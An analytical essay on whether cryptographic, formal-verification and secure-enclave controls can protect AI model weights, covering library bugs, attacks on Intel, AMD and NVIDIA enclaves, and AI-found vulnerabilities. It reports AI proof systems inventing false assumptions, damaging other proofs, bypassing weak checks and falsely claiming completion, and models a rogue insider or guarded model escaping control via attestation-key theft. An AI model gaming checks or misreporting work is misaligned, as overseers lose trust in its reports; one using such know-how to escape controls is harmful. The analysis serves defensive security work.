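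Threshold RSA divides a signing key much as Shamir's scheme does, and the dealer has to raise each key holder's number to various powers. CIRCL did this in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits and rounds off the rest. The rounding would not affect five directors with a quorum of three, because the largest power they need is 5², or 25. With 100 key holders and a quorum of 27, the largest is 100^26, a number with 53 digits. The dealer would then hand out wrong shares, and the group would either fail to sign or reconstruct the wrong key. Shamir's proof that too few shares reveal nothing still held. The error would lock a large board out of its own model but would not give a dishonest member control of it.

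Other bugs in the list are more useful to an attacker. An aggregate signature combines many people's signatures into one. A dishonest member who chooses her public key last can make it appear that her colleagues signed too, unless the verifier checks that the messages differ or takes an equivalent precaution. Attribute-based encryption attaches a rule to the encrypted file, such as "director AND security officer", so that only a key with both attributes should open it. To enforce the AND, the scheme splits a secret between the two conditions. CIRCL's code did this split incorrectly, and Chaliasos and Pham call the result a complete break of access control. A company that had used this code to encrypt its model weights could not have relied on the rule to keep unauthorized people out.

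All of these tools are newer than ordinary encryption, and fewer people use them or have read their code. A company that wants shared command may therefore have to accept less-tested software to get it.

People at zkSecurity checked every finding the AI systems made, and in six of the seven cases the firm's experts had written instructions for the model. The models rated four bugs higher than Cloudflare did and one lower. The director would have no experts to write instructions or check findings, though she needs only one usable bug and can test it on a chip.

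Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind its attack on HAWK, also found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries. Anthropic gave few details at first because maintainers had not yet fixed over 99% of the flaws the model had found across all kinds of software. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* describes a flaw, since fixed, in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use. It could have let an attacker forge a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. A key-release service uses certificates to check that a key belongs to a genuine chip. If the service ran code with a flaw like this, an attacker might get it to send the weights key to her own machine.

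### What a proof covers

Formal verification replaces tests on some inputs with a proof about all of them. The best-known example outside cryptography is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Australian researchers proved correct in 2009. It has fewer than 10,000 lines of C, and the proof took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Cryptographic libraries were verified later, and Firefox and Linux both use code from one of them, HACL*. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes HACL* as 245,000 lines of F*, a language designed for proofs. A compiler turns the F* code into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Researchers and doctoral students took many years to write HACL*.

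Ho and colleagues have verified 16,680 lines of SymCrypt code written in Rust, a newer language that prevents most memory errors. Their work in the proof language Lean is 237,160 lines long, about 14 for each line of Rust. Nearly half of the Rust is experimental code that Microsoft does not yet distribute.

A small function, simplified from their ML-KEM code, illustrates what they prove. ML-KEM often needs the remainder after division by 3329. Division is slow, so the function instead multiplies its input by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits, multiplies what is left by 3329 and subtracts the result from the input. For an input of 5,000, it correctly returns 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671. The theorem is that for every input below 6,658, the function returns the right remainder and does not crash. Someone could test all of those inputs, but the same kind of proof also works when there are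 too many inputs to test, such as every possible pair of 32-byte keys. The theorem does not cover larger inputs, so another proof must show that the rest of the program never supplies one.

Every such proof shows that a program matches a specification, and people have to get that specification right. Ho and colleagues copy the official standard into Lean almost line by line, so a reviewer can compare the two. Their ML-KEM specification is 308 lines long, while the Rust code is 2,349. They also run the specification on official test cases and prove facts about it, such as a limit on how often decryption fails.

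Proving that an algorithm is secure is a separate task from proving that code matches the standard. Almeida and colleagues prove that a draft of ML-KEM is secure if a variant of the learning-with-errors problem is hard, and then connect the draft to two fast implementations in assembly language. According to *ShannonProver* (2026), such work on ML-KEM took more than ten experts one or two years.

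Lean cannot read Rust directly, so two programs called Charon and Aeneas translate the code into a mathematical model. The theorems are about this model, so they may not hold for the program that runs if the translation is wrong. The tools also can't handle some features of Rust, including computations that run at the same time and share data, and people have to model such code by hand.

The compiler then turns source code into machine instructions, and Ho and colleagues assume it does so correctly. Amazon avoids this assumption for its fastest routines by proving properties of the assembly code itself. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026) reports 36 such proofs for ML-KEM and 27 for the signature scheme ML-DSA, covering correct results, memory safety and constant-time operation. For the surrounding C code, Amazon proves only memory and type safety.

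Even a proof about assembly code needs a description of what each instruction does. The SymCrypt team wrote its description from the chip makers' manuals and checked it against real processors, but still had to assume that the processors always behave as described.

### Bugs in a library advertised as verified

In February 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi and his firm, Symbolic Software, began publishing flaws in two of Cryspen's libraries, hpke-rs and libcrux. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen as promising "the highest level of assurance" from libcrux. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied that the known bugs were in unverified parts of libcrux and wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software announced three bugs in the verified code the same day.

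*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) eventually listed thirteen flaws in the two libraries. Nine were in code that nobody had claimed was proven correct, and four were in specifications and proofs. The table gives the main examples.

| Flaw | Where it lay | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the order of bytes | Unverified code | Real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal |
| Message counter that returns to zero | Unverified code | Repeated nonces |
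| Missing X25519 check | Unverified code | Predictable keys |
| Wrong rounding constant in ML-KEM | Specification | None on the running code, which was right |
| Missing step in ML-KEM encryption | Specification | None on the running code, which was right |
| Claim that certain 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | Proof | The build accepted a false statement |
| Wrong rule for multiplication in ML-DSA | Specification of fast processor instructions | Proofs that relied on the rule were unsound |

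In one setting, the wrong rounding constant would turn a compressed 0 into 832 instead of the standard's 0. The constant had been in the specification since August 2024. A finished proof would have exposed it, because the program and the specification disagreed, but the project's default settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. The false claim about 12-bit numbers went undetected for the same reason. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever ran the slow proofs.

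Bhargavan's narrower claim holds up fairly well, since the ML-KEM code that users ran was right in both cases where its specification was wrong. Kobeissi's complaint matters more for a buyer, because a company that saw the library described as "formally verified" could not have known that much of it had no checked proof. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly supports Kobeissi, puts the share of deployed ML-KEM code with checked proofs at 58.4%. Symbolic Software has an interest in the dispute, because it sells audits and released a rival to hpke-rs in May. But Cryspen adopted the firm's fixes, and Bhargavan has admitted that Cryspen handled the warnings to users badly.

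Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified library. He thinks Amazon manages them better, because it documents what its proofs leave out and runs the proofs routinely.

The dispute then moved to hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust into F*. For Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026), the firm wrote five small programs to look for differences between the Rust that runs and the model that F* checks. It found several:

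- For certain loops, the default translation let F* prove nothing about what the loop did. ML-DSA relies on such a loop to discard signatures that would leak the key.
- The model assumed that a program stops when a number grows too large, whereas the released version carries on with a wrong number.
- A programmer could tell F* to assume something false, after which it would accept a proof of anything.
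- F* had no description of how the cipher ChaCha20 rotates bits, so it could not tell a correct rotation from one that was off by a place.

F* marked three of the five programs as fully verified. Symbolic Software wrote these examples itself, so they show what hax can miss rather than bugs in libcrux. It also confirmed that hax works as promised on simpler code. The problem with loops can be fixed with one line, but others arise because hax translates code at too early a stage of compilation. Aeneas, which Microsoft uses, translates code at a later stage.

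### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Until this year, proving code correct often took far more work than writing it. Amazon's engineers wrote all their assembly proofs for ML-KEM by hand, and one 150-line routine needed 2,800 lines of proof. For the related scheme ML-DSA, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM code and proof as a pattern and asked for the missing counterpart. It drafted the proofs for one pair of routines, and a human expert corrected them within two weeks. With access to the proof checker, and again with an expert guiding it, the model helped finish the counterpart of the 150-line routine in one week.

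Microsoft reports a steeper drop. The SymCrypt team first took about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. By September, an AI agent could specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Lean (2026) quotes Ho as saying that the team now verifies code faster than it can write it. Ho and colleagues caution that their tools also improved over the same period, so AI does not explain the whole speedup. They estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. At three dollars a line, all 16,680 lines would cost about $50,000, half of what Anthropic spent on its attack on HAWK.

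The cheapest large proof so far comes from Sun and colleagues, whose system, CryptoProver, verified Curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $467. Three people had taken five months to produce the library's earlier proof. Sun and colleagues say the figures are not directly comparable, because people gave CryptoProver the top-level specification, a library of trusted facts and the order in which to work. The researchers had also tuned the system on Curve25519-dalek. CryptoProver then verified an implementation of the cipher ChaCha20, for which no proof existed, in 15 minutes for $4.14, again using a specification written by people.

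Other teams are building similar systems. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, whose employer sells verification, describe one in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026). The system gives production code to two commercial AI provers.

These systems also report false successes. An early version of CryptoProver reported that it had proved 97.1% of Curve25519-dalek. Human auditors found that the AI had invented eleven assumptions and presented them as settled facts, and that ten of them were false. Five other proofs had broken other parts of the library. The instructions forbade both, but no program enforced those rules. The AI never broke the rule against changing the specifications, which a program did enforce. Sun and colleagues added automatic checks that reject invented assumptions and damage to other parts of the library. Starting from scratch, the same model then proved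 corrected versions of all eleven statements for $45.

They also ran the model without those checks on a sealed machine. After more than seven hours and $1,117, it reported that it had finished, with seven errors remaining. It had tried 38 times to search the project's history, which might have contained an earlier proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, reports a similar case in which an agent bypassed a weak check and claimed success.

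A company that used its guarded model to verify its own licence checker should expect at least this much trouble. Nobody suggests that these models were trying to weaken the libraries, and a model that wanted to escape would have more reason to cheat. But the company does not have to trust the model's proofs, because Lean accepts each step only if a small, separate program confirms it, as Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed. People can concentrate on the theorem, the specification and the list of assumptions, which the model must not be able to change. Ho and colleagues let AI agents help write specifications, but they say this still needs expert design and review.

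### Whether cheaper proofs favour the defender

After maintainers fix a bug, an attacker can look for another. A proof that a program never overruns its memory rules out every bug of that kind, so if the proof's assumptions hold, even a cleverer attacker won't find one by searching longer. In verified code, Saarinen's argument that attackers will run out of flaws no longer depends on whether defenders search faster than attackers.

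Making proofs easier to produce also answers part of the pessimists' objection that programs keep changing. A change to verified code can invalidate its proof, and repairing proofs used to be slow and tedious, but Ho and colleagues now leave most of that work to AI agents. Verified code can also be fast. Their ML-KEM code encrypts and decrypts 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the C code it replaces.

Trying to prove the code correct would probably have exposed several of the CIRCL bugs. Nobody could have proved that each share lies on the dealer's curve, because that is false if the code rounds the numbers. A proof of the broken access rule would also have failed, provided the specification stated the rule correctly. A proof would have caught the missing check on aggregate signatures only if someone had remembered to include that check in the specification.

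The advantage is smaller for the parts that the proofs don't cover. In nine years, HACL*'s developers twice found mistakes in its specifications. Users more often found mistakes in the unverified C that accompanies the generated code, and an AI attacker would presumably start there. This C is 1,800 lines long, little more than 1% of the total.

Size is another obstacle. wolfSSL says its library has around two million lines. At three dollars a line, verifying it would cost about $6 million, and that assumes tools built for tidy Rust would work on old C. The program behind the director's ordinary account is likely to be even harder to verify, because it serves many users at once and depends on a lot of other software. If it has a bug she can exploit, she may reach the decrypted weights without attacking the licence checker.

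Falling costs therefore help the defender most where the code is small and rarely changes. A company could reasonably ask for checked proofs of its licence checker, its threshold signatures and the code that verifies attestations, but it can't yet expect them for everything that handles the weights.

### What a proof still assumes

Suppose the licence checker's specification requires it to accept a licence only if the signature is valid. A checker that accepted the same licence twice would still meet this specification, so the proof would succeed. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports real failures of this type. One program encoded data correctly for only one of the settings it was meant to support, and another used values in the wrong order when deriving a key. Both had passed every required proof because nobody had specified the property that failed.

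People can reduce this risk but can't be sure of removing it. Running the two faulty ML-KEM specifications on official test cases would almost certainly have exposed the errors, since their results differed from the standard's. A proof that decryption always recovers the original message catches another class of mistakes. Specifications are also much shorter than the programs, and those for everything Ho and colleagues verified total 2,827 lines. But a licensing protocol has no official standard to copy, so its designers have to work out for themselves what must never happen, including things that only a very capable attacker would think of.

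The assumptions about hardware are harder to check without testing the hardware itself. Neither CryptoProver nor the SymCrypt proofs cover leaks through timing. Bhargavan warns that an optimizing compiler can turn constant-time source code into code whose timing depends on secrets, and Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program is free of such leaks. Amazon's assembly proofs avoid the compiler but still rely on a model of the processor. Microsoft notes that even constant-time code is not enough on today's processors, because each new speed optimization may open a new side channel. It therefore also tests compiled programs for leaks, but testing cannot show that it has found them all. Even a valid proof does not protect a key if the processor leaks it while executing correct instructions, or if an attacker makes the processor execute them wrongly.

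## Weaknesses in enclaves, firmware and chips

Enclaves depend most on the assumption that a processor protects secret data, because the attacker may own the machine. Intel's SGX enclaves protect a single program, and its newer TDX enclaves protect a whole virtual machine. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's Confidential Computing extends the protection to graphics chips. Since the start of 2025, researchers have got around all four, mostly without AI, and in one case with equipment costing less than 50 euros.

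### What the makers leave out of the promise

Chipmakers claim to protect against an attacker who controls the operating system, but not against one who can open the server's case. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited secrecy against physical attackers and no protection against them altering or replaying data. It says it published these limits in 2021. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's threat model also exclude physical attacks.

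This limit is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the provider's guards keep strangers away from the machines. But many customers buy enclaves so that they don't have to trust the provider at all. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe blockchain networks that admit any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is located. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects to the limit because physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against.

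Controls on an AI model have the same problem whenever whoever they are meant to restrain has access to the building. The director has a pass to the machine room, and a state that had signed an AI treaty would keep its chips on its own territory, behind its own guards. In both cases, the makers' promise excludes the attacker who matters most.

### Reading the memory bus

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, connected to it by wires called the memory bus, so an enclave has to encrypt whatever it sends out. SGX on personal computers used encryption that also revealed tampering, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, far too little for a large model's weights. Intel raised the limit to a terabyte for its servers, but gave up the protection against altered and replayed data to do so. The server encryption is also deterministic, so the same value stored in the same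 place always produces the same encrypted block.

Repeated values reveal information even when they are encrypted. Suppose an enclave always stores the board's latest decision, yes or no, in the same place. Someone watching the bus sees one of two encrypted blocks each time. Once one decision becomes public, she knows which block means yes and can read every other decision without breaking the cipher or finding its key. Real secrets are much longer than one bit, but programs handle them in small pieces that repeat, so they can leak in the same way.

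In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an attacker could learn an enclave's secrets from the bus, because the processor did not encrypt the memory addresses it sent. The kind of equipment they used reportedly cost around $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves argued that such attacks were practical only in a laboratory. Three attacks in the autumn of 2025 made this argument very hard to defend.

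| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Administrator rights and limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of memory under SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000, second-hand | SGX attestation, and with it the secrecy of SGX |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000, second-hand | Attestation under SGX and TDX, secret keys under SEV-SNP, and the value of NVIDIA's attestation |

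Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory traffic. It gets past the software fixes that Intel and AMD made in response to BadRAM, an earlier attack on AMD's enclaves that needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. WireTap, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how the WireTap team extracted a server's attestation key. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with this key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection.

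Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, from the WireTap group, extended the method to DDR5, which the newest servers use.

TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for anyone guarding model weights. Chuang and colleagues took keys from machines that were fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. Attestation under both SGX and TDX depends on one enclave that Intel signs, so a key from a single machine let them vouch for machines that had no protection. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, with no enclave and passed NVIDIA's check without having to break the graphics chip.

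A director who did the same could get the weights key from the key-release service without her colleagues' shares, because every signature in her evidence would be valid. Unless the service kept a list of approved machines, she could even take the signing key from a server that didn't belong to the company.

Sharing one key among many machines increases the damage from a single compromise. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that stored the same master key in an enclave on each of its validating computers. Compromising one computer was enough to expose the whole network's secrets. A company that released the same weights key to all its servers would have the same weakness.

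Intel and AMD treated the findings as outside their responsibility. Intel did not enter WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for TEE.fail, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces none for Battering RAM. Intel does point to an integrity mode on its newer server chips, which gives some protection against Battering RAM but does not stop an attacker who only reads memory. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, NVIDIA acknowledged the TEE.fail report and was preparing a statement.

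Some customers have since started to check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or to accept only specific processors they know are in safe places. These checks are a reasonable defence for a cloud customer against a stranger who physically tampers with the hardware. They do little against the director, because she can reach the approved machines.

### Breaks that need no physical access

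Microcode is the set of instructions inside a processor that determines how it carries out the instructions in programs. AMD can correct it with signed patches, and the processor is meant to reject any others. In September 2024, engineers at Google told AMD that an attacker could fool this check. The attacker would need administrator rights on the server but no special equipment. AMD accepted that the flaw could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP.

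The flaw was in how the processor reduced a patch to a short fingerprint before checking its signature, not in the signature algorithm itself. For this step AMD had used CMAC, a function designed to let people who share a secret key detect tampering by outsiders. Someone who has the key can make two different messages produce the same result, which a cryptographic hash function is designed to prevent. Every processor in AMD's Zen family has to contain the key in order to check patches, so extracting it from one chip would compromise all the others that used it. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces the engineers' account, which says that the key in an early Zen chip was an example printed in a NIST publication and that AMD kept using it until at least the fourth generation.

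This involved no new mathematics, and a model trained on every published standard seems well suited to finding mistakes of this kind if it has access to the design.

For years, researchers have also used side channels and related faults to break into enclaves, often with software alone. After Meltdown and Spectre, the timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists Downfall, a 2023 attack on SGX, and CacheWarp, which that year became the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered data. TDXdown and Heckler affected TDX in 2024. HyperTheft, also from 2024, is closest to the director's purpose because it extracted a model's weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

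TDX relies on a module of low-level software as well as circuits, and Intel has invited other companies to inspect it. Before TDX went into production, Google and Intel examined 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten flaws, SecurityWeek reported in 2023. Microsoft and Intel later reviewed version 1.5, examining 29 possible lines of attack and confirming six flaws. Three of the six broke TDX's central security guarantee, either by allowing forged attestations or by letting an attacker take over the whole module. The reviewers had focused mainly on new features, including one that moves a protected virtual machine from one server to another while it runs. New features keep adding flaws to enclave firmware, as they do to other software, even though its makers know how much depends on it.

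### What AI has added so far

Google also reviewed version 1.5 of Intel TDX, over five months in 2025, this time with AI helping its engineers. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that could have completely compromised a protected virtual machine and four that leaked information. SecurityWeek reports that Intel has fixed all five and that the reviewers listed another 35 bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements.

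It is unclear how much AI contributed to these findings. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* attributes them jointly to three methods: reading the code by hand, tools that Google's team wrote for the purpose, and off-the-shelf AI, chiefly Gemini 2.5 Pro and the document assistant NotebookLM. The team used NotebookLM to navigate long specifications, a more modest task than finding flaws but probably a useful one, since few people know these documents well.

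AI had a larger part in an attack on Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple introduced with its M5 and A19 chips to stop attackers from exploiting memory errors. The protection builds on memory tagging, which assigns a small number, or tag, to each block of memory and a matching tag to the pointer that a program uses to reach it. If a program uses a pointer tagged 5 to access a block tagged 9, the chip detects the mismatch and stops the program.

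According to Calif, a security research team, Mythos Preview helped identify two bugs and assisted throughout the development of an exploit that gets past Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (*Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*). The exploit starts from an ordinary user account and ends with full control of the computer. Calif calls it the first public exploit of its kind to survive the protection on an M5 chip. TechRadar's *'This work is a glimpse of what is coming'* contrasts the five years Apple spent on the protection with the five days it took to get past it. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) quotes Calif's timetable, in which one member found the bugs on 25 April and the team had a working exploit by 1 May.

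Comparing years with days is a little unfair to Apple, which has to stop every attack, when Calif needed only one to work. Calif's members were also experienced, so the case shows how quickly experts can work with a strong model, but it is little evidence of what the director could do with one. The bugs were in the operating system, and Apple fixed them in an update about two months later. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* reports that the team had sent Apple 38 vulnerabilities between March and that update.

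Still, anyone who lets a guarded model run programs has reason to worry about this starting point, because the model has much the same access to its server as that ordinary user account. A hardware feature of this type may be what keeps the model from using a bug to take full control.

Intel says chips should make flaws found by AI harder to exploit. In *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs*, Mhassni (2026) observes that Mythos mostly finds memory errors, a kind of flaw people have always found and one that makes up about 70% of those Microsoft catalogues each year. She argues that AI now finds them too quickly and cheaply for defenders to depend on patching alone, and describes two main hardware defences.

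The first is a shadow stack. When a program calls a subroutine, it stores the address it should return to, and attackers often overwrite that address to take control. The chip therefore keeps a protected copy and stops the program if the two differ. Intel tested this against an exploit for a flaw that Mythos had found in the operating system FreeBSD. Calif had made the exploit with Claude Opus 4.6. It succeeded with the protection off, but when the protection was on, the system halted at the first corrupted address.

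The second defence is memory tagging for Intel and AMD processors, similar to the technology that Apple's protection is built on. Unlike a shadow stack, it can catch the memory error itself, before an attacker uses it to divert the program. Intel and AMD announced it in October 2025 and expected to publish the full specification late in 2026, so servers already in use will not have it.

Intel's test was encouraging but narrow. Its engineers had to write experimental patches to make FreeBSD use the shadow stack, and they ran an existing exploit that nobody had redesigned to avoid it. An attacker with a model would try an attack that does avoid it. Calif describes its Apple exploit as "data-only", meaning it changes data without diverting the program, so a shadow stack would not have detected it. Software has also been slow to adopt the feature. Intel has sold chips with it since 2020, but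 Mhassni's table shows that Linux, which runs most AI servers, uses it for applications and not for its own kernel.

None of this work concerns the flaws in memory encryption, and there is no evidence that AI can find flaws of that type. People found most of the enclave breaks on record. In their notices, the makers credit university researchers for the memory-bus attacks and Google's engineers for the microcode flaw. *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, from Arteris, which sells chip-design technology, notes that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had found a processor side channel, a flaw in boot firmware, or anything else at the silicon level. Bryant (2026), writing for Intel in *Breaking the Root of Trust*, explains that hardware flaws have historically been among the hardest to discover and require skills that software specialists lack.

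I give this silence only modest weight. Arteris is describing two models that will soon be out of date, and manufacturers can withhold news of a hardware flaw for a long time. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on the security processor, which manages SEV-SNP. AMD released the first fixes in November 2025 and published the notice nine months later. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic has companies use Mythos to look for flaws. Intel has been a partner since April 2026, and in *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing*, Manoharan expects guidance on firmware security to be among the project's most important results. If the partners have found a serious chip flaw, the public might not know yet.

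### Why a chip is harder to study and to repair

Chip makers publish little of their designs, whereas anyone can read the source code of OpenSSL. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs NVIDIA's system from scattered and incomplete information, because only one component, the kernel module that drives the graphics chip, is open source. For some of the other components, it offers only reasoned guesses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a conference talk on the same technology, notes that the system encrypts the contents of certain messages but not the information about how they are queued, and that the closed components still make analysis difficult.

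This secrecy slows attackers, whether or not they have a model. It also slows defenders, since customers can't check a design they can't see, let alone prove it correct. Only the makers' own engineers, and anyone who steals or buys the plans, can do that. Secrecy also doesn't last. Google's team worked out AMD's checking procedure and recovered its key without AMD's source code. If models make such reconstruction easier, closed designs will delay attackers for less time than they used to.

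Repairs take longer the closer a fault is to the silicon. Apple needed about two months to correct its operating system. For the AMD microcode flaw, 131 days passed between Google's report and the public announcement, because the fix had to go from AMD to motherboard and server manufacturers, and then to owners. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an ordinary system update can't fully fix the flaw and that owners need new start-up firmware from the manufacturer.

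Such a long chain also makes a secret hard to keep. In January 2025, before the announcement, the manufacturer ASUS mentioned the fix on a public web page. One of the engineers who had reported the flaw complained that nobody had let him see the patch until then. Google published its tools on 5 March, before AMD's target dates for the fix, which were April for its newest server chips and May for one older embedded line.

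The faulty check in AMD's chips was in permanent memory, which normally can't be repaired. AMD was somewhat lucky that the chips can load a corrected version every time they start, before anyone can install a bad patch. Their attestations can also show whether they have loaded it, so a key-release service can refuse chips that haven't. Designers have to build in a way to make such repairs before they know what will go wrong. Doing so also adds risk, since AMD's flaw was in the mechanism for installing corrections.

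Intel can't do the same for memory encryption. It told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the circuit responsible, and the researchers expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A fix requires a new chip, which would probably take less time to design and deploy than the four to eight years that Petrie and Aarne allow for flexHEGs, since it would be one change to an existing product. But servers already in use would remain vulnerable, and an attacker can choose the oldest machine that the key-release service still accepts.

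### Attacks that need hands

A model can't attach anything to a motherboard, so it would need somebody's help to carry out the memory-bus attacks. This is an advantage of hardware controls over software controls, where a model can do everything itself. The need for physical access doesn't protect against the microcode flaw, which required only administrator rights, or the worst of the TDX flaws, which an untrusted operator could have exploited. A company that has its model maintain its servers may give it those rights.

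The need for physical work protects much less against a person advised by the model than against the model alone. Chuang and colleagues built their device with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. They argue that a hobbyist could do the same, but that may be optimistic, since all six are specialists and what they demonstrated was that the equipment is cheap. Much of the difficulty was in understanding how the server arranges its memory, controlling the operating system and interpreting the recorded signals. A model can help with these problems of knowledge and programming, so the director would mainly have to do the soldering and visit the machine room.

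How much a model would help a novice is unknown. There seems to be no published test in which people without the relevant skills attempted such an attack with and without AI. Calif's success doesn't answer the question, because its members were experts and their attack used only software. Written advice is also least useful when a joint is badly soldered or a signal is too noisy to read. After a few failed attempts, a director might damage a server and have to explain the damage.

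Physical tampering leaves traces. Someone has to enter the room and open a machine, normally with the server switched off, and the company can record all of this. Casings that erase their keys when opened would make tampering harder still. But the records help only if somebody examines them and finds the visit odd, and the director has a plausible reason to be there. A Battering RAM device can also stay in place without drawing attention.

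Petrie and Ansari both take further reassurance from the fact that an attacker usually has to repeat physical work on every chip. An extracted attestation key removes that need, because it is a short piece of data that can be used to attest for any number of machines until the services that accept it learn of the theft and reject it. Somebody has to open one server to get the key, but after that the director, or the model itself, can use it without any more physical work.

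## Whether defenders can find and fix flaws first

A company can repair a flaw only after someone on its side finds it. Until every machine runs the repair, the director can use the flaw if she finds it too. Most of the software around the weights hasn't been proven correct, and nobody can patch a circuit. For those parts, the strength of the controls depends on who searches faster and how long repairs take.

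### A simple model of the race

Suppose an attacker finds a particular flaw at a rate *a* and defenders find it at a rate *d*. A rate of 0.1 a month means roughly a one-in-ten chance each month while the flaw stays hidden. Repair takes a time *T*, counted from the defenders' discovery until the last machine runs the fix. The attacker fails only if the defenders find the flaw before she does, which has probability d/(a + d), and she then misses it throughout the repair, which has probability e^(−aT). Her chance of ever getting a usable flaw is therefore

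1 − (d/(a + d)) · e^(−aT).

Suppose the defenders search ten times as fast as the attacker, with *a* = 0.1 and *d* = 1 a month, and repairs take one month. The defenders find the flaw first with probability 0.91, and the attacker misses it during the repair with probability 0.90. The product is 0.82, so the attacker finds the flaw before the defenders fix it 18% of the time. If the system has twenty such flaws, the probability that the attacker finds none of them in time is 0.82^20, or about 2%.

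The company does much better if it searches for six months and finishes the repairs before putting the system into service. Each flaw has a probability of e^(−6), about 0.25%, of surviving that search, so an average of 0.05 of the twenty flaws remain.

| Situation | Repair time | Attacker's chance of a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw | 1 month | 18% |
| Twenty flaws | 1 month | 98% |
| Twenty flaws, after six months of search before deployment | 1 month | 1% |
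| One flaw in silicon | 36 months | 98% |
| Twenty flaws in silicon, after the same six months of search | 36 months | 5% |

Defenders usually find a chip's flaws before attackers do, but attackers almost always succeed because defenders can do little about the flaws for three years. Searching a chip's design for flaws before manufacture is therefore far more useful than searching the finished chip.

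The model assumes that flaws are independent and equally easy to find, that both rates stay constant, that repairs work and that nobody adds new flaws. All are doubtful, and the assumption of equal difficulty matters most. Suppose ten of the twenty flaws are twenty times harder for both sides to find. Six months of search would leave about seven of those ten, and the attacker's chance of eventually finding one would rise from 1% to about 50%, though that might take years.

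### How fast each side can search

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks and measures each task's length by the time human experts need to complete it. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

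If *a* doubled every 4.7 months and nothing else changed, it would rise from 0.1 to about 0.6 in a year, and the attacker's chance of getting a single flaw would go from 18% to 65%. This is only an illustration, because a model that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily find flaws twice as often. AISI's test also has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the test can't measure how far the model's ability extends beyond them.

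*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, gives more direct evidence of what a search costs. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for ways to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. The director is in a similar position, although these engineers worked for the company that made the model and presumably had its tools.

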